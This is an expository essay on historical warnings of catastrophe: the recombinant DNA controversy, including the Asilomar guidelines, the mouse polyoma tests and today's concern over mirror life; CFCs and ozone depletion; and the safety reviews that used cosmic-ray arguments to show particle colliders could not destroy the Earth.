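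The British biologist Sydney Brenner argued for a further safeguard, later called biological containment. If scientists worked with a bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory, a spill would matter much less. The geneticist Roy Curtiss spent more than a year building one at the University of Alabama. His strain, χ1776, needed nutrients that are scarce in the gut, and bile salts killed it.

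In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, turned the Asilomar scheme into guidelines. It set four levels of physical containment:

| Level | Main precautions | Example from 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good laboratory practice | Genes from bacteria that already exchange DNA with *E. coli* |
| P2 | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes spray | Most plant genes |
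| P3 | Air flowing inward, all work in safety cabinets | Mouse genes |
| P4 | Airlocks, showers on leaving, sealed cabinets with gloves | Tumour virus genes |

Experiments with riskier genes also required a weaker host. The middle grade of biological containment allowed no more than one bacterium in 100 million to preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so around ten might still preserve it after a spill of that size.

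The guidelines bound scientists who took NIH money, and other federal agencies soon adopted them, but private companies could ignore them. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, worried about a planned P3 laboratory at Harvard, halted such work in the city for several months, then allowed it on the advice of a panel of residents. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

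### Testing the mechanism

The first useful evidence concerned the second step in the feared epidemic, survival in the gut. Nearly all the experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* taken from a patient in 1922 and kept in laboratories since. In June 1975 *Nature* published two studies, by H. Williams Smith and E. S. Anderson, in which volunteers swallowed billions of K-12 bacteria and researchers checked their stools for survivors. The strain disappeared within about a week and seldom passed a plasmid to the bacteria already in the gut. Over the decades K-12 had lost the outer sugar chains that help *E. coli* live there. The 1974 committee had imagined biologists using many strains, some of which would have settled in the gut easily.

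In June 1977 about fifty specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not make K-12 capable of causing an epidemic. Samuel Formal, an Army researcher, had already moved genes into it from *Shigella*, the bacterium that causes dysentery, without producing a strain that caused the disease. This was strong evidence because he had deliberately tried to do what others feared would happen by accident.

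Stuart Levy of Tufts University fed the disabled strain, χ1776, to volunteers and found that it survived for several days when it carried a common plasmid, longer than its designers had hoped. Opponents of looser rules cited his result. But the strain still died out, so the result weakened the case for relying on χ1776 more than the case that K-12 was harmless.

Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at NIH tested whether virus DNA could get out of the bacteria and infect an animal. They chose polyoma, a relative of SV40 that infects mice very easily, and put its complete set of genes into a plasmid in K-12 bacteria. They fed the live bacteria to some mice, injected them into others, and later checked the animals' blood for antibodies to the virus. Their own guidelines required P4 containment for this, so they had to wait for a suitable laboratory. The results appeared in *Science* in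 1979:

- **Live bacteria carrying one copy of the virus's DNA.** No mouse caught polyoma, whether the researchers fed or injected it. Each bacterium held dozens of plasmids, so a billion bacteria carried tens of billions of copies of the virus's genes.
- **Purified plasmid DNA, injected.** It was harmless until the researchers cut the virus's DNA free with an enzyme, after which it infected mice. This confirmed that the bacteria had copied the genes intact.
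- **Two copies joined end to end.** Some mice caught polyoma when the researchers injected purified DNA of this kind, or a bacterial virus carrying it. Mice that swallowed it did not.

The number of copies matters because polyoma's DNA is a ring, and splicing one copy into a plasmid breaks the ring in the middle of a gene. Two copies joined end to end contain a complete viral sequence with that gene intact, which a mouse cell can cut out and close into a working ring.

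Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* that December that the third result showed a new way for a virus to infect an animal. They were right that this could happen, but a laboratory accident would hardly ever inject purified DNA into anyone. If the cloned virus escaped, it would be inside live bacteria, and in that form it was far less dangerous than ordinary polyoma, which mice catch from one another.

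The environmental magazine Grist gives a harsher account, based on the work of the historian Susan Wright. Scientists planning the tests wanted "a slick New York Times kind of experiment" that would calm the public, and one of them called the choice "molecular politics". Grist also charges that even the weakened bacteria gave some test animals tumours, and that no major journal published the disturbing results. The second charge is at least overstated, since Rowe and Martin's group published its tumour tests on hamsters in *Science* in September 1979, including tumours from purified recombinant DNA. Wright's criticism of the planning is fairer, because the tests covered only one virus in one weakened strain and the planners had an interest in a simple answer.

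Other findings also suggested that the risk was low. In 1977 biologists discovered that long stretches of DNA that don't code for protein interrupt most animal genes. Bacteria cannot remove these stretches, so an animal gene dropped into *E. coli* by chance will seldom make a working protein. By 1979 more than 250 studies had made and grown recombinant molecules without any sign of harm. This was limited evidence of safety, because 250 studies in a row would be harmless about 8 per cent of the time even if one in a hundred caused harm, and because scientists had taken precautions in these studies.

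### Relaxing the rules

NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments in December 1978. From January 1980 it let scientists do most work with K-12 at P1, and in April 1982 it replaced the remaining bans with a requirement for review. That October the US Food and Drug Administration approved human insulin made by *E. coli*. The manufacturer grew the bacteria in tanks holding thousands of litres, whereas in 1976 the limit without special permission had been ten litres.

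NIH now wants to replace the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft published in August, proposes extending their scope to all biohazards, including natural microbes that cause disease, while "removing red tape for low-risk research".

### Whether the precautions were sensible

By 2007, Berg thought that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but that without data "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach." In 2015 he added that the committee members had privately believed the experiments carried little or no risk, though nobody could say the risk was zero. AI Impacts quotes both remarks. On present knowledge, the warning of an SV40 epidemic was a false alarm. The experiments on people and mice showed that the feared mechanism failed at more than one step, and biologists worldwide have since cloned genes in K-12 for decades without an epidemic.

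Watson became the best-known critic of the burden the rules placed on research, and came to regret signing the letter. The rules did slow some work. In September 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took a team to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because it needed P4 conditions to clone the human insulin gene. After weeks of work behind airlocks, the team found that it had cloned rat insulin by mistake. Its rivals at the company Genentech had already succeeded by building the human gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines did not cover.

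But the policy did little harm compared with the danger people feared. Most experiments resumed within a year or two, NIH loosened the rules as results came in, and insulin still reached patients in 1982. That is why the early version of Berg's verdict holds up, although the policy would be harder to defend if there had been no way to gather evidence and end it.

Other critics complained that Asilomar had left out too much, because the organisers kept to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans. Berg had been writing to the bioethicist Leon Kass about these questions before the 1973 meeting. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points out that Asilomar did not include Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained that threat to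 the others.

The 1974 letter led to a voluntary moratorium among scientists who published their work, but this had no effect on people who meant to cause harm. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, and within two years it had started a large secret programme that used genetic engineering to make them. Its scientists made plague and anthrax bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which was the kind of experiment the letter had asked everyone to postpone.

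Commercial interests went largely undiscussed too. Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen and Boyer method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976.

### Mirror life

In February 2025 scientists met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the conference. Among other subjects, they discussed mirror life, which nobody has made yet. The fear of it resembles the fear of 1971 in several ways.

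Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. A laboratory might be able to make one, but WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

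The danger arises because living things recognise each other's molecules by shape. The immune system must cut up a bacterium's proteins and display the pieces before it can make strong antibodies, and human enzymes could hardly cut mirror proteins. Most antibiotics would not fit their targets either, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce inside mirror ones. A mirror bacterium might therefore grow unchecked in people, animals, crops and soil.

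The weakest part of this mechanism is food. A mirror bacterium could not digest most natural sugars and proteins, because they would have the wrong handedness for its enzymes. It would have to live on simple molecules that have no handedness, such as glycerol, unless somebody engineered it to use ordinary sugar. *E. coli* can grow on glycerol alone, but nobody knows how well a mirror strain would compete on glycerol.

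Scientists warned of the danger of mirror life as early as 1992, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), but nobody assessed it thoroughly for another three decades. Meanwhile, public agencies in the United States, China and the European Union funded early work towards mirror cells, some of it as recently as 2019. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries, some of whom had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, published a warning in *Science* with a long technical report. They urged that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

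Most experts think it would take ten to thirty years to make a mirror cell, the range given in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026). WHO expects it to take at least a decade. But chemists can already make mirror proteins, including enzymes that copy mirror DNA. Some scientists think research should stop short of making a mirror ribosome, the structure that builds a cell's proteins, because it would supply one of the largest missing parts of a mirror cell.

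*Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, has called for a global forum to agree on red lines. By the end of 2025, a group of experts called the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund was warning that research with other aims might make mirror cells possible. The United States took the firmest step on 20 July 2026 with its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal money for dangerous changes to microbes and, in a footnote, for the "creation of mirror organisms". Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

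Like the guidelines of 1976, the policy works through funding. It encourages but does not require institutions that take no federal money to follow similar rules, and it acknowledges that stopping all such research would need new legislation. It does not cover purely computational design unless a country or institution of concern is involved. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy, reported that no government had yet passed a law against mirror life and that scientists disagreed about a ban at this stage. It also quoted researchers who feared that the policy's vague wording would stop useful work on ordinary diseases.

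*Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (GESDA, 2026) describes a debate at WHO headquarters in which Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva foundation GESDA, argued for a few narrow red lines instead of sweeping rules. Mirror molecules are already promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and broad restrictions could hold them back. GESDA also notes that philanthropies and networks concerned with human extinction have backed much of the recent alarm, though their motives don't affect whether the biological risks are real.

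Society would lose much less by giving up mirror bacteria than it would have lost by giving up gene cloning. WHO sees few benefits beyond scientific curiosity, since chemists can probably make enough mirror molecules without the bacteria. The warning has also come earlier, possibly a decade or more before anyone can make mirror bacteria, whereas Berg's committee wrote when dozens of laboratories could already do the experiments.

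The evidence will be harder to get, however. Rowe and Martin could put a mouse virus into a weakened strain, lock it behind airlocks and see whether mice fell ill. The equivalent test of mirror life would require making the organism that scientists warned against making in 2024. Scientists can still test parts of the mechanism by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins and mirror versions of bacterial surface sugars, and by measuring how fast ordinary bacteria grow in blood or soil when they can use only nutrients without handedness. If ordinary *E. coli* starved on that diet, a mirror strain that had not been re-engineered should starve too.

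## Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer, 1971 to 1987

In 1974 two chemists in California warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from the Sun's ultraviolet light. Scientists tested the mechanism over the following years, and unlike the tests of recombinant DNA, these supported the warning. Governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

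### How ozone blocks ultraviolet light

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, the layer of air between roughly 10 and 50 kilometres up. The standard measure of ozone is the Dobson unit. According to NOAA (2026), the American government's weather and ocean agency, 100 units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. The typical amount overhead is only about 300 units, or three millimetres.

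Ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength than visible light and carries more energy. Sherwood Rowland, one of the two chemists, noted in his 1995 Nobel lecture that simple molecules usually break apart when they absorb the most energetic kind. This makes ozone, and ozone in turn absorbs the light:

1. O₂ + ultraviolet → O + O
2. O + O₂ → O₃
3. O₃ + ultraviolet → O₂ + O

The loose oxygen atom from the third reaction usually joins another oxygen molecule and makes ozone again, so a small amount of ozone can keep turning ultraviolet light into heat. Ozone is lost for good when a loose atom reacts with an ozone molecule to form ordinary oxygen (O + O₃ → 2O₂). That reaction is slow on its own, and the warnings of the 1970s were about substances that speed it up.

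A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which raises the risk of skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. Losing 1 per cent of the ozone increases the light that causes sunburn by a little more than 1 per cent.

### Supersonic aircraft

The first warning was about supersonic airliners, which would fly in the stratosphere. In March 1971 the atmospheric physicist James McDonald told Congress that water vapour from their engines would thin the ozone and cause thousands of extra skin cancers. A congressman ridiculed him for his interest in flying saucers.

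Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, thought the water mattered much less than the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. The planned aircraft would have added about 10 per cent to the water in the stratosphere but doubled its nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone in two steps:

1. NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂
2. NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The nitric oxide (NO) comes out of the reaction unchanged and can react again, so it acts as a catalyst. In 1971 Johnston estimated, in *Catalytic Reduction of Stratospheric Ozone by Nitrogen Oxides*, that the nitrogen oxides emitted in two years by 500 aircraft flying at 20 kilometres could cut the ozone shield by about half. An earlier study had concluded that these nitrogen oxides could be ignored.

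Kristen Brida writes in a profile for the foundation that commemorates America's national science medals that the study was controversial because it implied that people could damage the environment on a global scale. Congress had already stopped paying for the American aircraft in March 1971, mainly because of its cost and noise. But Johnston's paper and lobbying helped bring about a federal research programme on the stratosphere that ran from 1972 to 1975.

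Laboratory measurements in 1977 changed the forecast for supersonic aircraft. They showed that nitric oxide reacts with HO₂, a reactive molecule derived from water vapour, many times faster than chemists had assumed. The reaction produces NO₂, which sunlight splits to release an oxygen atom that makes new ozone. Nitrogen oxides could therefore add ozone low in the stratosphere. In 1978 Poppoff, Whitten and colleagues at NASA calculated that 100 advanced supersonic aircraft would increase total ozone by 0.03 to 0.12 per cent.

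The forecast then changed direction again. By the end of the 1980s, models predicted that 500 aircraft flying at 22 kilometres, using the engines of the time, would reduce global ozone by about 20 per cent, though cleaner engines might have cut their nitrogen oxide emissions tenfold. *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a 1999 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, also projected that supersonic aircraft would reduce ozone.

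No one tested the forecast in the air, because airlines did not want the aircraft. Only fourteen Concordes, built by Britain and France, entered regular service, and they flew lower than Johnston had assumed. He had found a real mechanism, but the fleet needed to trigger it was never built, so his warning was neither a clear false alarm nor a prevented disaster.

### The chlorine reactions

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers introduced them around 1930 to replace refrigerants that could burn, corrode metal or poison people. They also worked well as propellants, and by 1968 companies were selling 2.3 billion CFC spray cans a year, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*.

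In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock measured the chlorofluorocarbon CFC-11 in the air over the Atlantic. The amounts implied that nearly all the CFC-11 ever made was still in the atmosphere. Lovelock wrote that the compound posed "no conceivable hazard". The chemist Sherwood Rowland wondered what would eventually happen to it, and gave the problem to Mario Molina, who had just joined his laboratory at Irvine.

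Rowland and Molina (1975), in *Chlorofluoromethanes in the environment*, explained that the gases are chemically inert and barely dissolve in water, so neither rain nor reactions in the lower air remove them. Over decades they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light that never reaches the ground breaks them apart. Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, published in *Nature* in June 1974, described what the freed chlorine does. For CFC-12, the main propellant, the reactions are:

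1. CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet → CClF₂ + Cl
2. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
3. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The third uses up an oxygen atom that would otherwise have formed another ozone molecule, and frees the chlorine to repeat the cycle. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already worked out this cycle while studying rocket exhaust and volcanoes, but neither source seemed likely to supply much chlorine.

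The cycle stops when the chlorine atom reacts with something else, such as methane, and becomes hydrogen chloride. Other reactions can free the chlorine again, but eventually the hydrogen chloride sinks into the lower air and rain washes it out. Before that happens, one chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, according to a summary from Columbia University, or more than 100,000, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The count depends on the altitude and on whether it includes ozone destroyed after the atom is freed again.

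Because CFCs last so long, most of the damage would come later. CFC-12 has a lifetime of about a century, so the atmosphere removes roughly 1 per cent of it a year. In the early 1970s, emissions were adding about 10 per cent a year to the amount already in the atmosphere. Even if emissions had stayed constant, the gas would have accumulated until yearly removal matched yearly emissions, at about ten times the early 1970s level. Molina and Rowland gave a range of 10 to 30 times for the two main CFCs.

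### Objections and changing estimates

DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, told Congress in 1974 that the theory was speculative and lacked concrete evidence, but promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. DuPont's doubts had some basis, because nobody had yet detected chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere or seen any loss of ozone. Defenders of CFCs also argued that volcanoes release far more chlorine than CFCs do. But volcanic chlorine is mostly hydrogen chloride, which dissolves in water, and rain removes nearly all of it before it reaches the stratosphere.

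The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. Manufacturers elsewhere continued to use them in spray cans, and sales of CFCs for foam, solvents and car air conditioning kept growing.

The US National Academy of Sciences estimated several times how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed constant:

| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
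|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7 per cent, with a range of 2 to 20 |
| 1979 | 16.5 per cent |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 per cent |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 per cent |

Forecasts of ozone loss changed because chemists kept measuring reactions more accurately. Early in 1976 Rowland and Molina themselves reported that chlorine nitrate, a compound of chlorine and nitrogen oxides, lasted longer than they had thought. This lowered the estimates, because chlorine held in that compound does not destroy ozone. The 1977 measurement that changed the aircraft forecast from an ozone loss to a gain raised the forecast loss from CFCs, because the reaction measured produces hydroxyl (OH), which frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride. Later measurements lowered the CFC forecast again. The 1984 figure also allowed for other gases, and for new ozone low in the stratosphere that would offset losses higher up.

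By then the problem looked smaller than it had in 1974, and DuPont had stopped its research on substitutes.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

The British Antarctic Survey had measured the ozone above its station at Halley Bay since the late 1950s. In May 1985 three of its scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported in *Nature* that the October average had dropped from about 300 Dobson units to about 200, mostly since the mid-1970s.

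A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values. Its software marked readings below 180 units as suspect, and scientists were still checking them when Farman's paper came out. NASA had kept the data and soon used them to map the whole hole, although people often say that its computers threw them away.

Over Antarctica in spring, about a third of the ozone had already gone, although the Academy had just forecast an eventual worldwide loss of 2 to 4 per cent. Like the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, the modellers had left out reactions that mattered. They had calculated reactions between gases, in which most of the chlorine in the lower stratosphere stays locked up as hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. In the Antarctic winter, below about −78 degrees Celsius, thin clouds of ice and frozen acid form there, and the two compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud particles:

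HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The polar vortex, a ring of strong winds around Antarctica, keeps the cold air in place. When the Sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine molecules (Cl₂) into atoms, which destroy ozone. Much of the nitrogen stays frozen in the clouds as nitric acid (HNO₃), so little is left to bind the chlorine again.

Molina and Rowland's third reaction needs loose oxygen atoms, and these are scarce under the weak polar sun. Two chlorine monoxide molecules can instead join together, and sunlight then frees both chlorine atoms:

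1. ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂
2. Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2Cl + O₂
3. 2Cl + 2O₃ → 2ClO + 2O₂

Some scientists thought that changing winds or the solar cycle had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. On 16 September 1987 a NASA research aircraft flew into the hole from Chile, and its instruments showed chlorine monoxide rising steeply at the edge, just where the ozone dropped. Rowland and Molina had been right that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but nobody had predicted how fast it would act or where it would do the most damage.

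### The Montreal Protocol

On the same day, delegates in Montreal adopted the treaty that limits CFCs, before scientists had explained the hole. It required countries to freeze CFC use at the 1986 level and then halve it by about 1998, with ten extra years for developing countries. DuPont had announced its support for international limits a year earlier.

Halving emissions would not have stopped the build-up, because by 1987 emissions of CFC-12 were adding nearly 5 per cent a year to the amount in the air, while natural processes removed about 1 per cent. But the treaty provided for regular scientific reviews and let its members tighten the limits. They agreed in 1990 to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 moved the date to 1996.

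Stolarski told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the protocol to work as well as it did, and called himself "pretty naive about the politics".

### A world without controls

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer …?*, simulated the atmosphere as it would have been without the Montreal Protocol. They assumed that production of CFCs and similar chemicals grew by 3 per cent a year from 1974, more slowly than it had grown before. In the simulation, 17 per cent of the world's ozone was destroyed by 2020 and about two-thirds by 2065.

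In the simulation, the hole over Antarctica lasted all year, and another opened over the Arctic. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero by 2058 because the air there became cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, the summer ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled at northern mid-latitudes. People in a city such as Washington would have sunburned in about five minutes.

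*It's official*, a post by geologists on the blog All-geo, pointed out two omissions in the simulation. It left out the warming of the sea surface by CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases, and it did not fully work out how the extra ultraviolet light would affect the chemistry of the lower atmosphere. The simulation also assumed that nobody would act and that production would grow by 3 per cent a year, reaching about fifteen times its 1974 level by 2065. Governments would surely have stepped in once people were getting sunburnt within minutes.

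The simulation is better read as a test of what the mechanism could do than as a forecast of how people would have behaved. Later controls would still have meant lasting damage, because the CFCs already in the air would have gone on destroying ozone for decades. In 2012, researchers at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research also found a worldwide collapse of the ozone layer, using a separate model.

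### Recovery

The 2022 international assessment projected that, if countries kept to their policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates and reports that ozone-destroying chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole. Scientists have released the executive summary of the next edition, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

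The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, and the mass of missing ozone at its peak was more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). An unusually strong polar vortex made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with a peak area of 27.1 million square kilometres, more than twice the area of the United States. NOAA reported that it would have been up to about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

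The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because its members assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that emissions of these chemicals contradict the assumption. *Repair delayed* (2026), an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reports that these emissions and debris from spacecraft could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

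### What an observer could have known in 1975

In 1975 nobody could point to any missing ozone. The expected loss so far was about 1 per cent, too small to pick out from natural changes. But an observer could have checked the earlier steps in the mechanism:

| Step | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs accumulate in the air | Lovelock's measurements at sea | 1971 |
| Ultraviolet light breaks them apart | Laboratory measurements | 1974 |
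| Chlorine destroys ozone quickly | Laboratory measurements | By 1974 |
| CFCs reach the stratosphere and break up there | Air samples from balloons and aircraft | 1975 |
| Chlorine monoxide is present in the stratosphere | Balloon instruments | 1976 |
| Ozone declines | Farman's measurements at Halley Bay | 1985 |

DuPont's complaint about missing evidence was fair for the last two steps, but it had not shown that any earlier step failed. The theory was also testable. If balloons had found as much CFC in the upper stratosphere as in the lower, ultraviolet light would not have been breaking it up, and the warning would have been unfounded.

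An observer could also have worked out the consequences of waiting. The amount of CFC-12 in the air roughly doubled between 1974 and 1985, and much of that gas will still be there in 2050. Giving up the spray cans was a small sacrifice by comparison, since pumps, roll-on sticks and other propellants already existed.

These checks would not have separated the CFC warning from Johnston's so easily. Both relied on a catalyst that chemists had studied in the laboratory, and in 1975 the Academy took both seriously. The clearest difference was that factories were already making about 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs a year, while the 500 aircraft were only planned. Governments could wait to see whether anyone ordered the aircraft. The aircraft forecast also depended on a balance between reactions that destroy ozone and reactions that make it, so one new measurement could change the forecast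 from a loss of ozone to a gain.

Nobody in 1975 could have known how large the danger was. The Academy's estimate of 2 to 20 per cent ozone loss, published the next year, allowed for uncertainty only in the reactions chemists already knew about, which did not include those on ice clouds.

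## Particle colliders, black holes and strange matter, 1999 to 2008

A particle collider accelerates two beams of atomic nuclei or smaller particles to nearly the speed of light and makes them collide. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together, and newspapers asked whether it might destroy the Earth. The question arose again in 2008, when CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was finishing the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). As in 1945, physicists could not test the danger directly, but similar collisions have been happening in nature for billions of years, and they could estimate how many.

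### How the alarm began

Walter Wagner, who had worked on cosmic rays as a student at Berkeley, wrote to *Scientific American* asking whether RHIC might create a black hole. The magazine printed his letter in July 1999 with a reply by the theorist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how Wilczek tried to calm the fear of black holes, then added as an afterthought that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC would make strangelets, lumps of a new form of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) his comments set off a surge of media inquiries. The London *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

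Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, Jaffe and Busza, to review the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they considered three mechanisms.

### Three mechanisms

A black hole is a mass squeezed into a space so small that not even light can escape its gravity. A tiny one, if it lasted, might settle inside the Earth and swallow the whole planet. Jaffe and colleagues estimated how close RHIC could come to making one using the ratio 2*GM*/*Rc*², where *M* is a mass, *R* the radius of the space that holds it, *G* the constant of gravity and *c* the speed of light. A black hole forms when the ratio reaches 1. Even assuming that all the energy of a collision between gold nuclei was packed into the smallest possible space, they got 10⁻²². Their own inputs give about 3 × 10⁻³³, so they overstated how close RHIC could come by about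 eleven powers of ten.

Vacuum decay would be a change in empty space itself. Some physicists have speculated that the vacuum is like very pure water that stays liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. A violent enough collision might create a bubble of a more stable vacuum, which would grow at the speed of light. Matter as we know it could not exist inside the bubble.

The strangelet mechanism is the most complicated. Protons and neutrons consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays. But quarks of the same kind cannot share the same state, so quarks added to a dense lump must occupy states of higher and higher energy. Strange quarks could fill low-energy states of their own, which might save more energy than their extra mass adds. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that matter made of all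 three kinds, called "strange matter", could be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Ordinary nuclei would not turn into it by themselves, because many of their quarks would have to change at once.

A negatively charged strangelet would attract an atomic nucleus, which is positive, and absorb it. The strangelet would then capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and attract another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) wrote in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that at about 0.3 billionths of a gram the strangelet would be heavy enough to sink to the centre of the Earth. It might then convert the whole planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius, releasing enough energy to resemble a supernova. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would repel nuclei, gather electrons and remain in the surrounding material like an unusual atom.

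### Counting nature's collisions

Cosmic rays are nuclei and other particles that fly through space, some of them with far more energy than any collider can provide. The argument that they make colliders safe has five steps, which can be followed with RHIC's figures:

1. **Match the energy.** Two beams that meet head-on can put all their energy into the collision. A cosmic ray that hits a nucleus at rest spends most of its energy pushing the debris forward. To match a collision energy *E* it needs about *E*²/2*m*, where *m* is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, 0.94 billion electronvolts (GeV). RHIC collides each pair of protons or neutrons at 200 GeV, so the cosmic ray needs about 21,000 GeV for each proton or neutron in it.
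2. **Choose a target.** The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its rock, which contains iron. On Earth they mostly hit the light nuclei of the air, which are less likely to form strangelets.
3. **Count.** Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 2 × 10²² collisions of iron with iron have taken place on the Moon at RHIC's energy or above.
4. **Notice that the Moon is still there.** If the chance of disaster were much more than one in 2 × 10²² per collision, the Moon would probably have gone.
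5. **Multiply by the collider's total.** RHIC's planners expected 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years, which gives an upper bound of 10⁻¹¹ on the chance of disaster.

The argument works well for vacuum decay without further correction. A bubble that started anywhere within range would already have reached us, so collisions throughout the visible universe count as evidence. The astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees made this calculation in 1983. Jaffe and colleagues updated it and counted about 10⁴⁷ iron collisions, which gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability of vacuum decay at RHIC. If only nuclei as heavy as gold count, the bound is 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

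### Fast strangelets and slow ones

The comparison with cosmic rays hitting the Moon is weaker for strangelets. RHIC's two beams have equal and opposite momentum, so a strangelet made there might be almost at rest, while one made on the Moon would keep much of the cosmic ray's motion and might fly off at nearly the speed of light. Strangelets, like nuclei, would be fragile, and Dar and colleagues estimated that one moving faster than about a tenth of the speed of light would probably break up when it hit another nucleus. The lunar rock would therefore destroy the fast strangelets, but a slow one made at RHIC could come to rest intact in a magnet or a concrete wall.

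Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by counting only one lunar collision in a million. They also varied the nuclei and the energy, because they thought strangelets would form more easily at the lower energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator.

| Collisions counted on the Moon | Number | Upper bound on disaster over RHIC's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
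| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold or similar on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold or similar on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 (no limit) |

AI Impacts words the bound of 10⁻⁵ as "one in ten thousand", but it is one in a hundred thousand.

Dar and colleagues made the worst possible assumption, that collisions produce only slow strangelets. The Moon's survival is then no evidence that RHIC is safe, so they considered rare head-on collisions in space between cosmic rays of nearly equal energy. A strangelet from such a collision would be slow. It would stop in the thin gas between the stars and end up in a new star, which it would consume. If *p* is the chance that one heavy collision makes a slow strangelet, a star like the Sun would contain on average about 10¹⁶ × *p* such strangelets.

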